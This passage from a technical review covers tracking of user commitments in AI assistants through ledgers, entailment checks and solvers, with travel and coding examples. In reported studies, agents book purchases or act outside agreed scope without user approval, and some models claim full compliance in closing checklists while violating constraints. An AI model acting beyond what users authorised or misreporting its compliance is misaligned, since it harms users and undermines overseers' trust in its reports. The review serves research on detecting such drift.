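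A ledger also has to show whether each promise is still open. In a separate test, the researchers gave Gemma a correct record of each promise and its recipient but didn't update it after a cancellation. Gemma then carried out cancelled promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, because the record still listed them as open.

### Comparing two translations

One way to find extraction errors is to translate the same text twice and look for cases in which the results differ. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, did this with written procedures, such as an airline's rules for its service agents. For each task, GPT-5.4 wrote a list of checks on the agent's tool calls. Separately, it wrote a formal model of which calls the procedure allows in which situations. The solver Z3 then searched for two kinds of disagreement, in sequences of up to 16 calls:

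1. A sequence passes every check but breaks the formal model. The checks may be too weak, or the model too strict.
2. The formal model allows a sequence, but one check rejects it. That check may be too strict, or the model too permissive.

A language model decided which side to repair, for up to five rounds.

The same method would work on the Sunday ban. If one translation were the narrow version and the other the broad one, the solver would look for an itinerary that satisfies

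$$\text{narrow} \wedge \neg\,\text{broad}$$

and could return the flight that leaves on Saturday at 21:50. The assistant could then ask: "Would a flight that lands at half past midnight on Sunday be all right?"

Of the 703 tasks that GPT-5.4 generated, 285 made it into the final benchmark. The share ranged from 26% for a long manual on cabin safety to 71% for the airline rules. The researchers didn't review the unresolved cases, so it's unclear how many were mistranslations. More rounds of repair might have saved some of them.

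The method detects an error only when the two translations disagree, so if both overlook the return flight, the solver reports nothing. Anand and colleagues inspected every task that passed the automatic checks and found none in which the two translations shared an error, but their source was a complete written procedure. A four-word chat message leaves much more for the model to guess, and it may well guess the same way both times.

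### What a wrong entry does to later checks

Later checks compare each reply with the ledger, so an extraction error affects all of them until someone corrects it. In the itinerary with the late Saturday flight, both flights break the commitment if the traveller meant the broad version, but the check misses this if the ledger contains the narrow one. In the reverse case, the check raises two false alarms, and a repair step might replace a good itinerary with a more expensive one before the traveller sees the original. If the entry is missing, every Sunday flight passes.

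Missing entries also limit how much drift any check can catch. Let $r$ be the share of commitments that the software records correctly, and $s$ the share of violations that the check detects when the entry is correct. If the assistant is equally likely to break recorded and unrecorded commitments, the share of violations caught is

$$r \times s$$

With the 69% recall of Tang and colleagues' detector and a perfect check, about 31% of broken promises would go unnoticed.

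The same errors distort measurements of drift. An entry that is too broad raises the measured rate, and a missing entry lowers it. Kawada's puzzles came with the true constraints for comparison. For real conversations, people would first have to label what each speaker had accepted, and the history of MultiWOZ suggests that those labels would need checking too.

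## How does entailment-based commitment tracking work, and how reliable is it?

Entailment-based tracking stores each commitment as an ordinary sentence and checks whether later replies contradict it. Kawada suggests this approach for open conversation, but only in one sentence, and did not build it. Other researchers have built most of the pieces for chatbots, personal agents and interactive stories. In one system, a ledger and a check before each action made personal agents much less likely to act without permission. But comparing sentences in pairs misses violations that depend on several facts together. Most alarms can also be false, because most replies break no commitment.

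### From a sentence to a verdict

A tracker of this kind could work in five steps:

1. Record each commitment as a complete sentence, along with who stated and accepted it, what it covers, and whether it is still in force.
2. Split the assistant's reply into claims that each state one thing.
3. Pair each claim with the ledger entries it could affect.
4. Label each pair as entailed, contradicted or neutral.
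5. Act on the label, for example by rewriting the reply, asking the user or blocking a tool call.

Suppose the ledger holds three commitments and the assistant writes: "The cheapest flight leaves on Sunday at 9:40. It costs €89 and includes a cabin bag."

| Ledger entry | Most relevant claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller takes no flights on Sunday. | The proposed flight leaves on Sunday at 9:40. | contradicted |
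| The fare is below €200. | The proposed flight costs €89. | entailed |
| The booking includes a checked bag. | The proposed flight includes a cabin bag. | neutral |

The first label is a warning unless the entry's status shows that the traveller has since lifted the ban. The entry's scope also matters, because "no flights on Sunday" may cover only the outbound flight.

It makes sense for the software to act on weaker evidence of a violation when the assistant is about to buy a ticket than when it is only suggesting a flight. A false alarm about a suggestion leads to an unnecessary rewrite. Before a purchase, a false alarm means asking the traveller an unnecessary question, but a missed violation could cost them the fare.

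### Commitments broken by silence

The third row of the table is harder to interpret. "Neutral" is a good result for a prohibition, because a reply that doesn't mention Sunday flights hasn't proposed one. A requirement can be broken by leaving something out, and a reply that never mentions the checked bag gets the same harmless-looking label. The two kinds of commitment therefore need different rules:

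$$\text{prohibition broken: at least one claim contradicts it}$$

$$\text{requirement unmet: it is due, and no claim entails it}$$

A checker that looks only for contradictions could miss omissions, which are more common. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated coding conversations, for example, models left out requirements far more often than they did something forbidden.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of interactive stories, gives each commitment one condition for satisfaction and another for violation. A goal such as "the player obtains the evidence" stays *pending* until something in the story clearly satisfies it.

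A travel assistant would also need to know when it must meet a requirement. It can suggest a flight first and add the bag later, but booking a ticket without the bag breaks the commitment. The ledger entry should therefore include a deadline, in this case the booking.

### Chatbots that contradict themselves

These checks come from research on chatbots with inconsistent personalities. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) begins with a chatbot that says it is a lawyer and, one question later, a doctor. The paper treats the problem as a task of labelling sentence pairs.

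The sentences came from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which people played characters described by lines such as "I love country music". Annotators reduced each line to a triple, such as *(i, have_pet, dog)*. A program then matched the triples to sentences from the conversations and used them to label pairs of sentences. It labeled two sentences with the same triple as entailment. If one sentence said that the speaker was short and the other that the speaker was seven feet tall, it labeled the pair as a contradiction. It labeled pairs about unrelated facts as neutral.

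This produced 310,110 training pairs. The best classifier labelled 88.2% of the test pairs correctly, and 92.5% of those whose labels human annotators had confirmed. A similar classifier trained on image captions got only 47% of the confirmed pairs right, so accuracy on one kind of text is little evidence of accuracy on another. A classifier trained on chat about pets and music would need to be tested on flight bookings or code before anyone relied on it there.

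Welleck and colleagues used the classifier to choose between possible replies. It compared each candidate with every line of the chatbot's persona, and a contradiction moved the candidate down the list:

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the candidate's original score, $c_i$ is the classifier's highest confidence that the candidate contradicts a persona line (zero if it finds no contradiction), and $s_1 - s_k$ is the gap between the scores of the first and $k$th candidates. With $\lambda = 1$, a top candidate with a contradiction confidence of 1 drops to $k$th place.

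In conversations with people, the share of replies that users marked as contradictory fell from 23% to 19%. Correcting for how strict each user was gave estimates of 25% and 16%, with uncertainties of 8 and 6 points, so the improvement is plausible but not precisely measured.

The dataset also defines contradiction more loosely than a commitment tracker should. It counts two statements as contradictory if the same person is merely unlikely to say both, such as that they look forward to a basketball game and that they dislike sporting events. By that standard, a traveller's remark that they dislike early mornings might contradict the choice of a 6:00 flight, even if they never ruled one out.

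### From built examples to real conversations

Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) built the dataset DECODE, presented in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, to cover more than personal facts. They asked people to continue existing conversations so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. They collected 17,713 such conversations, and three other annotators confirmed the contradiction in 4,121 of them.

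They compared two ways of using a classifier called RoBERTa. One version read the whole conversation at once. The other compared the last line $u_n$ with each of that speaker's earlier lines and kept the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

In this formula, $S$ is the set of the speaker's earlier lines and $f$ is the estimated probability that two lines contradict each other. The table gives the percentage of conversations that each version classified correctly.

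| Test | Whole conversation | Pairs of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by people | 96.9 | 93.2 |
| Conversations between people and chatbots | 70.0 | 84.7 |
| Contradicted lines removed | 34.4 | 78.4 |

In the last test, the researchers deleted the earlier lines that the final line contradicted, so the right answer was always "no contradiction". The version that read everything still reported a contradiction in about two thirds of cases. Apparently, it had learned what contradictory last lines tend to look like and wasn't checking them against the earlier lines.

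Half of the conversations in the first two tests contained a contradiction, far more than in ordinary use. Nie and colleagues therefore also ran the classifiers on the complete chatbot conversations, which had 381 contradictions in 8,933 utterances. The pairwise version found 74% of the contradictions (about 283), but only 24% of its alarms were correct, and roughly 900 were false. Even these conversations had more contradictions than usual, because the researchers had told some participants to provoke contradictions.

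The classifier appeared far more effective when it was also used to evaluate the replies it had selected. Nie and colleagues had the chatbot BlenderBot generate 40 possible replies at a time and used the classifier to pick one that it did not label contradictory. Contradictions fell from 29.0% to 1.1% according to the classifier, but from 31.8% to 25.6% according to human judges. A system that revises replies until they pass a checker therefore needs a different checker, or people, to measure how much drift remains.

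Later researchers also used entailment in training chatbots. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) attributes continuing inconsistency partly to a training objective that doesn't model consistency. *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending* (2022) describes work that used entailment labels as a reward in reinforcement learning. *MoCoRP* (2025) lists further variants, including a chatbot with a separate memory for entailment relations. These systems mostly aim to keep a chatbot's personality consistent, which is a narrower goal than getting it to keep its promises.

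DECODE's pairwise method compares only lines by the same speaker, so it would have missed the Sunday flight if the assistant had accepted the traveller's ban with only "Understood". The ban would then appear only in the traveller's message, and "Understood" doesn't contradict the flight. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't follow reasoning across speakers. A ledger avoids this problem by combining the request and its acceptance into one sentence.

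### The Grounding Layer

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Trip+ group) presents the Grounding Layer, the closest thing to a working tracker for personal agents. It addresses whether the user and the agent agreed on anything at all, a problem that comes before drift.

In one test scenario, the assistant announces that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user either answers "make that the default going forward" or ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept the invitation if the user agreed to the default, and ask the user first if they ignored the proposal.

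Even with the full conversation history, four models handled both versions correctly in only 3 to 14% of pairs. Memory systems, which store notes about the user between sessions, often recorded the assistant's proposal but not the user's reaction. In one case, the assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject. The memory system listed this as the user's preference, and all four models later bought an audiobook on that basis without asking.

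Recording an assistant's proposals without recording whether the user accepted them can make the assistant more likely to carry out proposals the user ignored. In one memory system, adding the text of the proposals raised the share of ignored proposals that Qwen3.8-Flash carried out from 26% to 53%. Adding whether the user had accepted each proposal lowered the share to 29%.

The Grounding Layer has three parts:

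- A *ledger* records each arrangement, who proposed it, its scope, the supporting dialogue and any earlier version. Its status can be confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected. A proposal by the assistant stays pending until the user accepts it.
- A *gate* holds every tool call that would change something outside the conversation. A model finds the relevant ledger entry, decides how the action relates to it and checks whether the scope applies. Fixed rules then allow the call or require the agent to ask.
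- A *provenance check* searches the original conversation for proposals or revisions that the ledger may have missed.

The gate works much like steps 3 to 5 of the procedure above, but it checks an action instead of a sentence. It doesn't need to split a reply into claims, because a tool call already specifies what the agent is about to do.

The table gives percentages without and with the Grounding Layer. "Both versions right" is the share of pairs in which the agent acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one. "Unauthorised" is how often it acted on an ignored proposal or outside the agreed scope.

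| Memory | Both versions right, DeepSeek-Flash | Both versions right, Qwen3.8-Flash | Unauthorised, DeepSeek-Flash | Unauthorised, Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6 → 56 | 13 → 49 | 51 → 13 | 53 → 12 |
| Mem0 | 7 → 37 | 13 → 49 | 22 → 9 | 39 → 10 |
| A-Mem | 13 → 43 | 9 → 53 | 38 → 11 | 55 → 10 |
| MemOS | 21 → 44 | 13 → 41 | 33 → 8 | 57 → 9 |
| LangMem | 17 → 36 | 21 → 51 | 30 → 9 | 44 → 8 |

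These are large improvements, but the agents still got about half of the pairs wrong. Unauthorised actions had become fairly rare, so many of the remaining errors were probably questions about things the user had already approved.

The ledger's own contribution is less clear. Chen and colleagues also used the MemOS memory system to test a version with the same rules and access to the original dialogue but no ledger. Adding the ledger raised the share of correct pairs from 27% to 44% for DeepSeek-Flash. For Qwen3.8-Flash, the share rose from 36% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of Qwen's gain therefore came from checking the action against the conversation.

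If the gate itself fails, the original tool call goes ahead, which is a risky default for a purchase or a deletion. The main test measures whether agents act on agreements that never existed, so it doesn't measure drift, which means breaking real agreements. The scope tests come closer to measuring drift. In one, the user accepts video calls "for calls with Leah only", and three of four models later set up a video call with someone else.

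Real conversations are also less clear-cut than these scenarios. Of 395 proposals that assistants made in public chat logs, users explicitly accepted 7% and ignored 24%. In 41% of cases, users carried on with the proposed activity without saying whether they agreed to it as a lasting arrangement.

### Auditing a story

Ma and colleagues' story benchmark checks every reply against a complete set of written commitments. It turns 100 film plots into games in which one model narrates and another plays a character who tries to break the story. Each game starts with a ledger of facts and an average of 12 commitments, which are conditions that must remain true, constraints on the order of events, or goals.

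After each of the narrator's replies, an auditing model looks for conflicts with the facts, the commitments and the player's action. In the *Iron Man* game, the player might say, "I activate my Mark I armor and fly away from the desert base." If the narrator allows this, the auditor finds a conflict with the recorded fact that Tony Stark hasn't begun building any armour. It also finds a broken commitment, because his forced labour in the workshop has to come first. A second check reviews each reported conflict before the game ends. If no conflict remains, the auditor updates the ledger.

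The strongest narrator, GPT-5.2, was still free of conflicts after 20 turns in 42% of games. Across six models, 24 to 54% of games ended with a broken commitment and 40 to 68% with a contradicted fact (some with both). The contradicted facts resemble commitment drift more closely because the narrator had established many of them itself, while the plot commitments came from the benchmark and the narrator never had to accept them. With GPT-4o-mini as narrator, 26% of games with a hostile player had a broken commitment, compared with 9% of games with a cooperative player.

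The choice of auditor also changed the results. For the same narrator, GPT-4o-mini, the rate of broken commitments was 26% with GPT-5.4-mini as auditor, 32% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% with GPT-5.2. Part of the difference may arise because the auditor's decisions affect when each game ends. Ma and colleagues report correlations above 0.96 between the auditors, but these seem to compare summary figures such as overall conflict rates, so they don't show that the auditors flagged the same replies.

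Human experts reviewed 100 final results and disputed four, all involving facts that may have changed during the story. For example, "Dallas is on the bridge" and "Dallas is standing in the doorway" conflict only if Dallas had no time to walk there. The review is good evidence that the violations the auditor flagged were mostly real, but weaker evidence about the ones it missed, since a reviewer who checks how a game ended may not notice a conflict the auditor overlooked earlier.

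### What pairs of sentences can't show

Welleck and colleagues state that their method doesn't consider relationships that take more than two sentences to express. Many travel commitments do. Suppose the traveller has set a limit of €400 for the whole trip, and the reply contains three claims:

- The flights cost €180.
- The hotel costs €150.
- The train to the coast costs €90.

Each price is compatible with the limit, so all three pairs are neutral. The total is €420.

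Kawada's formula for finding the constraints that an answer breaks avoids this problem by comparing each ledger entry with the entire answer:

$$\mathcal{V}_t = \{\,c \in L_t : \neg\,\mathrm{SAT}(\{c\} \cup \Phi(A_t))\,\}$$

The set $\mathcal{V}_t$ contains every constraint $c$ in the ledger that is inconsistent with the answer's assignments $\Phi(A_t)$. This is enough for Kawada's puzzles, where a complete answer determines whether each constraint is met. An entailment checker that splits the reply into separate claims misses violations that depend on their combined total.

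Comparing each entry with the whole reply still doesn't catch every conflict, because a reply can be consistent with each of two commitments but not with both together. Suppose the ledger contains "We leave on Friday" and "We stay three nights", and the assistant writes only "Your flight home is on Tuesday". Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't, because three nights from Friday is Monday. A Tuesday return fits a three-night stay that starts on Saturday, or a Friday departure with a four-night stay. A solver would report the three statements as a minimal unsatisfiable subset, but a pairwise check finds only conflicts between two statements.

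Dates are hard to check even within a single pair. "The flight leaves on 14 March 2027" breaks the Sunday ban because that date is a Sunday, but a checker can detect this only if it converts the date to a day of the week before comparing the pair.

Negation can cause both false alarms and missed violations. "I left out the 9:40 on Sunday because you don't fly on Sundays" respects a ban on Sunday flights, although it mentions one. If the software shortens this to the claim "There is a flight on Sunday at 9:40", it removes the part that made the reply acceptable and may report a violation. The software can also miss a violation in "There's no reason to avoid the Sunday flight", which recommends the flight in words that look like a refusal.

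A capable language model can handle each of these examples if it sees all the relevant sentences and works through them. The software could therefore give a judge the full ledger and the full reply instead of separate pairs. But Kruthof's DriftBench shows that even a judge that sees everything can miss violations.

### A judge that missed most violations

To validate DriftBench's judge model, Kruthof had people rate 110 of the research proposals, with three raters for each. The people and the model both labelled the same 486 individual constraints. The people found 61 that the proposal stretched or violated, including 27 outright violations. The model found 26 and labelled none of them as outright violations.

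The judge's overall scores missed even more. People found at least one violation in 30 proposals and none in another 79. The judge gave a low score (2 or less out of 4) to only seven proposals. Five of these had violations, so low scores missed the other 25. Flagging any score below 4 would catch more of them, but would also flag more sound proposals.

One possible reason is that only the judge saw the model's closing checklist, which nearly always reported full compliance. Kruthof removed the checklist before showing the proposals to the human raters. A commitment tracker should also ignore an assistant's claim that it followed the rules and check only what the assistant proposes or does.

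The human labels are also imperfect. In the same 55 proposals, one rater marked 31 violations and another 86. Language models' verdicts depend on both the model and its instructions. With the original prompt, the judge scored 9% of the non-compliant proposals written under pressure below 3. When told to be sceptical, the judge scored 87% of them below 3, in a test on five of the seven models.

High agreement between two checkers can be misleading when violations are rare. Kruthof wrote programs that test numerical constraints, such as a budget cap, and compared their results with the judge's. The results matched in 96.3% of 2,981 cases. But both methods passed nearly every case, so they would have matched almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.16.

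Judges do better when the question is simpler. In Wang and colleagues' compaction study, the judge only had to decide whether a summary still contained a constraint, and it matched a human rater every time. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check whether a stored memory showed that the user had accepted a proposal, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. Both tasks involve checking what a text contains, whereas deciding whether a long plan obeys a rule also requires working out what the plan implies.

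### How many alarms would be false?

A checker makes many comparisons for each reply, and each one is a chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose the ledger holds 12 commitments, about the average in Ma and colleagues' stories, and a reply contains 5 claims. That makes 60 pairs. If the checker wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of pairs, and its errors are independent, the share of sound replies that it flags is

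$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%$$

Suppose that 5% of replies drift and the checker catches 90% of those. Out of 1,000 replies, 50 drift and the checker catches 45. It also flags about 430 of the 950 replies that don't drift, so only 45 of its roughly 475 flags are correct, or about one in ten.

With an error rate of 0.1% per pair, the result is much better:

| Wrong alarms per pair | Sound replies flagged | Alarms that are right |
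|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 45% |

So even a checker that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless pairs would raise slightly more false alarms than real ones. The share of false alarms grows as the assistant becomes more reliable. If only 1% of replies drift and the checker has the higher error rate, about one alarm in fifty is correct.

These percentages depend on assumptions that no one has measured for commitments. The errors probably aren't independent, because one badly worded entry can cause several false alarms in the same reply. If so, the checker would wrongly flag fewer replies than the calculation suggests. DECODE offers a rough comparison from real conversations, where about 4% of the utterances contained contradictions and 24% of the alarms were correct.

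A second check, like the one in Ma and colleagues' audit, could remove many false alarms. If it dismissed nine out of ten wrongly flagged replies and kept 95% of the real violations, about 86 of the 475 alarms in the first example would remain, and half of those would be right. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and the same model may well misread the same ambiguous sentence twice.

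Making fewer comparisons also reduces false alarms. If the software compares flight claims only with commitments about flights, it might need to check 6 pairs instead of 60. At an error rate of 1% per pair, it would then flag about 6% of sound replies, the same improvement as cutting the checker's error rate to 0.1% and still checking all 60 pairs.

The software may not select the one entry that matters. In 94% of Chen and colleagues' test pairs, the memory system A-Mem stored enough of the conversation to show whether the user had accepted a proposal. It retrieved that evidence in none of them, because short answers like "make that the default" hardly mention the topic. Writing each commitment as a full sentence should make it easier to find. The Grounding Layer avoids the search by showing the agent the whole ledger, which is practical while the ledger stays short.

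## Which commitments need a solver, an entailment check or a code tool?

The choice in tracking commitments in open conversation is whether to translate the conversation into formulas before the check or to judge the text directly. Translation suits dates, prices and other exact values, but a language model has to judge whether a hotel is quiet. Kawada suggests tracking these commitments by entailment "rather than SAT solving", but a solver can decide entailment too. For code, existing tools can find old names, but they can miss cases where an agent starts using one again.

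### How a solver decides entailment

A claim follows from a set of premises if the premises can't all be true while the claim is false. To test this, a solver adds the opposite of the claim to the premises. If the enlarged set is unsatisfiable, the premises entail the claim. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, train language models to run such tests with Z3. If $P$ stands for the premises and $c$ for the claim, the possible results are:

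$$\text{entailed: } \mathrm{SAT}(P) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{SAT}(P \wedge \neg c)$$

$$\text{contradicted: } \mathrm{SAT}(P) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{SAT}(P \wedge c)$$

$$\text{open: } \mathrm{SAT}(P \wedge c) \wedge \mathrm{SAT}(P \wedge \neg c)$$

Textual entailment labels a statement *entailed*, *contradicted* or *neutral* given a set of premises. Suppose a trip starts on Friday and lasts three nights. These premises entail a Monday flight home, because they can't be true together with "The flight home is not on Monday." They contradict a Tuesday flight. A departure before noon is neutral, because the premises leave the time open.

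The solver also has to check that the premises are consistent, because contradictory premises entail everything. If the ledger listed the same trip as lasting both three nights and four, the test without $\mathrm{SAT}(P)$ would count any return date as proved.

Logical entailment depends only on the formulas. Someone who reads "You have a bed in a six-person dormitory" will conclude that the traveller has no private room. A solver can derive that only if a formula states that a dormitory bed is not a private room.

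A solver that tests only for consistency, as in Kawada's drift check, can miss an omission that breaks a commitment. A booking that doesn't mention the required checked bag passes because it could still include one. The solver should therefore test whether the booking details *entail* that a bag is included. *SymStep* (2026), a method for checking a model's reasoning step by step, can similarly accept an invented claim that is consistent with the earlier steps.

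### Translating first or judging the text

If the formulas are right, a solver checks all the commitments together and its result is exact. But if the translation into formulas leaves out the return flight, the solver will accept a return on Sunday. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves the meaning of the text.

A model that judges the text directly doesn't need formulas and can use background knowledge, but it offers no proof. Its verdict can also change between runs on the same text, and *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) reports that reasoning models reversed a substantial share of their verdicts this way. Using a model to check a translation into formulas has the same problem. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), solvers give rigorous but partial feedback on a translation, while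 language models can assess its full meaning but can't guarantee that the assessment is correct.

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by having five models answer the same questions either directly or by writing formulas for Z3 to solve. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the four datasets.

| Model | ProofWriter: direct → solver | FOLIO: direct → solver |
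|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 → 94 | 95 → 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 → 58 | 93 → 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 → 49 | 93 → 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49 → 67 | 90 → 56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 41 → 75 | 90 → 73 |

The solver helped three models on ProofWriter and none on FOLIO. The paper's abstract attributes a loss of 44.5 points to "factual" tasks, but the loss occurred on FOLIO, which tests first-order logic. Translating problems into formulas therefore does not always help, even when the problems are about logic. The researchers attribute the losses to errors in writing the formulas.

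Newer models do much better. In *Sequent-Prover*, Qwen3.6-27B could revise its formulas over several solver calls. Even before the researchers trained it for the task, it answered correctly in 99.1% of attempts across 37 benchmarks, including these two. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the formulas were right, because the model gives the final answer itself. Before training, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, was correct in 85.6% of attempts, but only 76.5% were both correct and backed by a meaningful solver result.

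### Planning a trip with a solver

A solver can also build the plan. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for TravelPlanner, the benchmark that gives each request in a single message. A language model first breaks the request into steps written in ordinary language, then turns each step into Python code that looks up flights, hotels and prices and passes the constraints to the Z3 solver.

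For example, a trip to two cities in five days needs three journeys. If $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the days of these journeys, counted from 0, the code asserts

$$t_0 = 0, \qquad t_2 = 4, \qquad t_0 < t_1 < t_2$$

Given enough time, Z3 will either find a plan or prove that none exists. This guarantee covers only the constraints in the code and the data the system has looked up. Hao and colleagues stopped the solver after 30 minutes, a limit that affected 1.3% of the 1,180 requests.

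The table gives the percentage of requests for which each method produced a plan that met every constraint.

| Method | Validation set (180 trips) | Test set (1,000 trips) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| o1-preview writes the plan | 10.0 | not tested |
| Mistral Large with solver | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 with solver | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus with solver | 93.3 | 93.9 |

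Most failures with the solver were trips that got no plan. On the test set, the Claude version produced no plan for 4.6% of trips and a plan that broke a constraint for about 1.5%. Z3 can't violate a constraint that is in its formulas, so these errors presumably arose in the translation into formulas.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers tuned their prompts on other trips from the same benchmark. The tests also didn't measure drift, since each request came in one message. But the method could prevent some drift in conversation. If the software adds each new request to the formulas and solves the whole set again, any new plan must still meet the earlier constraints that remain recorded.

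Constraints that the developers didn't foresee are harder. Hao and colleagues wrote a second set of requests that included non-stop flights, particular airlines and types of attraction. The model could encode these without new worked examples, but only after the researchers added several lines to the prompt describing the new constraints. If a traveller says "nothing with a lot of stairs" in the twelfth message, the prompt won't include a description of that constraint, and the travel database may have no data on stairs.

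The second set consisted of 39 impossible requests, such as trips with too small a budget. The solver identified the conflicting constraints, and the model looked for alternatives and suggested a change, which a simulated user could accept or refuse. Within ten rounds, the system reached a workable plan in 79% of cases on average. Without the solver, it did so in 25% of cases, but that version had only one round. When the user refused to change the budget, the full system succeeded in 59% of cases. Any change the user accepts releases or revises a commitment, so the software must update the ledger before it checks the next plan.

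### Combining formulas with judgements

Many commitments are only partly formal. "A quiet hotel, near the beach or with a pool" has a clear logical structure:

$$\text{quiet} \wedge (\text{beach} \vee \text{pool})$$

A solver can combine the three parts, but someone has to decide whether a given hotel is quiet. In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026) divide the work this way with Logitext. They mark the clauses of a document that need judgement and link them with formulas. A language model judges each marked clause, and the solver Z3 works out what the answers imply together. (A different Oh led the work on *Flex-TravelPlanner*.)

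Logitext can also generate text. Z3 chooses truth values that satisfy the formulas, such as those describing a quiet hotel with a pool but no beach. The language model writes a text to match, checks it against each clause and revises it if necessary. If the revisions keep failing, Z3 rules out that combination and chooses another.

In an enlarged test on ten classification tasks from two public collections, Logitext beat ordinary prompting with examples on seven. But its average accuracy works out lower, at 62% against 64%, because it did much worse on two tasks. On one of these, about certification in supply chains, Logitext scored 33% and ordinary prompting 72%. The researchers had not yet repeated the content-moderation tests, which they considered the most favourable to Logitext.

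Some errors came from judging a clause in isolation, and a model that read the whole text got those cases right. Others came from treating a list of examples as a list of requirements. Similarly, a travel ledger could record "somewhere relaxing, like a spa or a garden" as a requirement for both a spa and a garden.

Mazza and Levi's system also divides the work between models and code. It compiles a written policy into a program in which small models answer narrow questions and ordinary code does the counting. A ledger could do the same, with a model extracting prices from an itinerary and code adding them up.

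### What code tools find after a rename

Suppose an agent has renamed `customer_id` to `client_id`. These tools can look for what it missed:

| Tool | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | In languages that check names before running, uses of the old name that no longer refer to anything | Uses that still refer to something, and text inside strings |
| Type checker | Undefined names, and fields that a type no longer has | Fields of objects whose type it can't determine |
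| Language server | References it can link to the definition, which it can rename together | Names the program builds while running, and usually files in other formats |
| Text search | The exact characters `customer_id` in any file it searches | Variants such as `customerId`, and whether a match refers to the same thing |

Several kinds of leftover can escape the first three tools:

- **A string:** `"SELECT customer_id FROM orders"`
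- **Configuration:** `sort_by: customer_id`
- **Documentation:** a sentence telling users to supply `customer_id`
- **Dynamic access:** `getattr(order, "customer_" + "id")`
- **A related name:** a function called `find_customer`, which no reference links to the variable

A text search for `customer_id` finds the first three. It misses the fourth because the program builds the name at runtime. Mazza and Levi describe this weakness of pattern matching as being "blind to anything their patterns do not literally contain". A test might expose the dynamic access, but only if it runs that line. Whether `find_customer` should change too depends on what the user meant. Agents in Bellur and colleagues' study struggled with coordinated renaming for this reason.

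Some leftovers are correct, and the ledger entry should list them as exceptions. For example, if the database column is still called `customer_id`, changing the query would break it.

The tools have a larger gap when an agent returns to the old name in new code:

```python
def send_invoice(customer_id):
    return find_orders(customer_id)
```

This function defines `customer_id` as its own input, so a type checker won't report the name as an error, and a language server treats it as a new variable. If the user wanted `client_id` throughout the project, this is the failure in Kawada's coding example, though the program may still work correctly. Searching the newly added lines for `customer_id` would catch it.

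### One ledger for a trip and a coding session

The invented ledger below combines commitments from both settings. The right check depends more on the evidence than on whether the commitment is about travel or code.

| Commitment | Check | Evidence needed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flight may leave or land on Sunday | Date comparison or solver | Local departure and arrival times for every flight | The ledger covers departures only, so a landing after midnight passes |
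| The trip costs at most €400 | Sum or solver | Every price, with fees and currency | The software counts a missing fee as zero |
| Leave on Friday and stay three nights | Solver | All dates proposed so far | The check compares each date separately and misses a conflict |
| The hotel is quiet | Language model judges the text | Recent reviews and the hotel's location | The model relies on the hotel's own advertising |
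| Ask before booking | Block on the booking tool | Approval of this particular booking | The software takes "looks good" as permission to pay |
| Use `client_id` in new code | Text search of the added lines | Both names and the permitted exceptions | The search misses `customerId` |
| Existing invoices must still work | Automated tests | Tests that cover invoices | No test covers an unusual invoice |
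| Explain each change before editing | Log for the order, language model for the content | Messages and edits with their times | The model accepts a vague sentence as an explanation |

The first two checks rarely need a solver once the itinerary is complete, because a short program can compare the dates and add up the prices. A solver is useful while some choices are still open, because it can determine whether any remaining choice would meet all the constraints.

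The explanation rule needs two checks. The log shows whether the explanation came before the edit, but a person or a model must also read it. For the booking rule, a model can help interpret the traveller's approval, but the software itself should enforce the block.

### Locating the violated constraint

If a check reports only that a conflict exists, the model still has to find the cause. Kawada's proposed set $\mathcal{V}_t$ would narrow the search by listing each ledger constraint that conflicts with the answer. But because each constraint is tested separately, the set can miss a conflict when an incomplete answer is compatible with each constraint but not with all of them together.

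Suppose $f$ is the price of the flights and $h$ the price of the hotel. The traveller has set a limit of €400 and accepts only direct flights, which cost at least €180. The ledger then contains

$$c_1: f + h \leq 400 \qquad\qquad c_2: f \geq 180$$

The assistant proposes a hotel for €250 and hasn't chosen a flight yet. The solver gets these results:

| Constraints tested with $h = 250$ | Result |
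|---|---|
| $c_1$ alone | satisfiable, for example with $f = 100$ |
| $c_2$ alone | satisfiable, for example with $f = 200$ |
| $c_1$ and $c_2$ together | unsatisfiable, because the total is at least €430 |

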